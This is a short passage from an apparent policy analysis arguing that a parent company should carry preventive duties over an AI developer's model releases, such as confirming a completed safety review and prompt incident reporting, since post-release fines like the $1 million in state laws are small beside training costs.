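The parent should also have duties before anything goes wrong, since most of the benefit comes from prevention. If P can order a release, it should have to make sure that A has finished its safety review and that anyone at P who learns of an incident tells A at once. A named executive at P could confirm both in writing. Fining P after the release would be a poor substitute, especially at the amounts in the state laws, since $1 million is a small part of the cost of the run.
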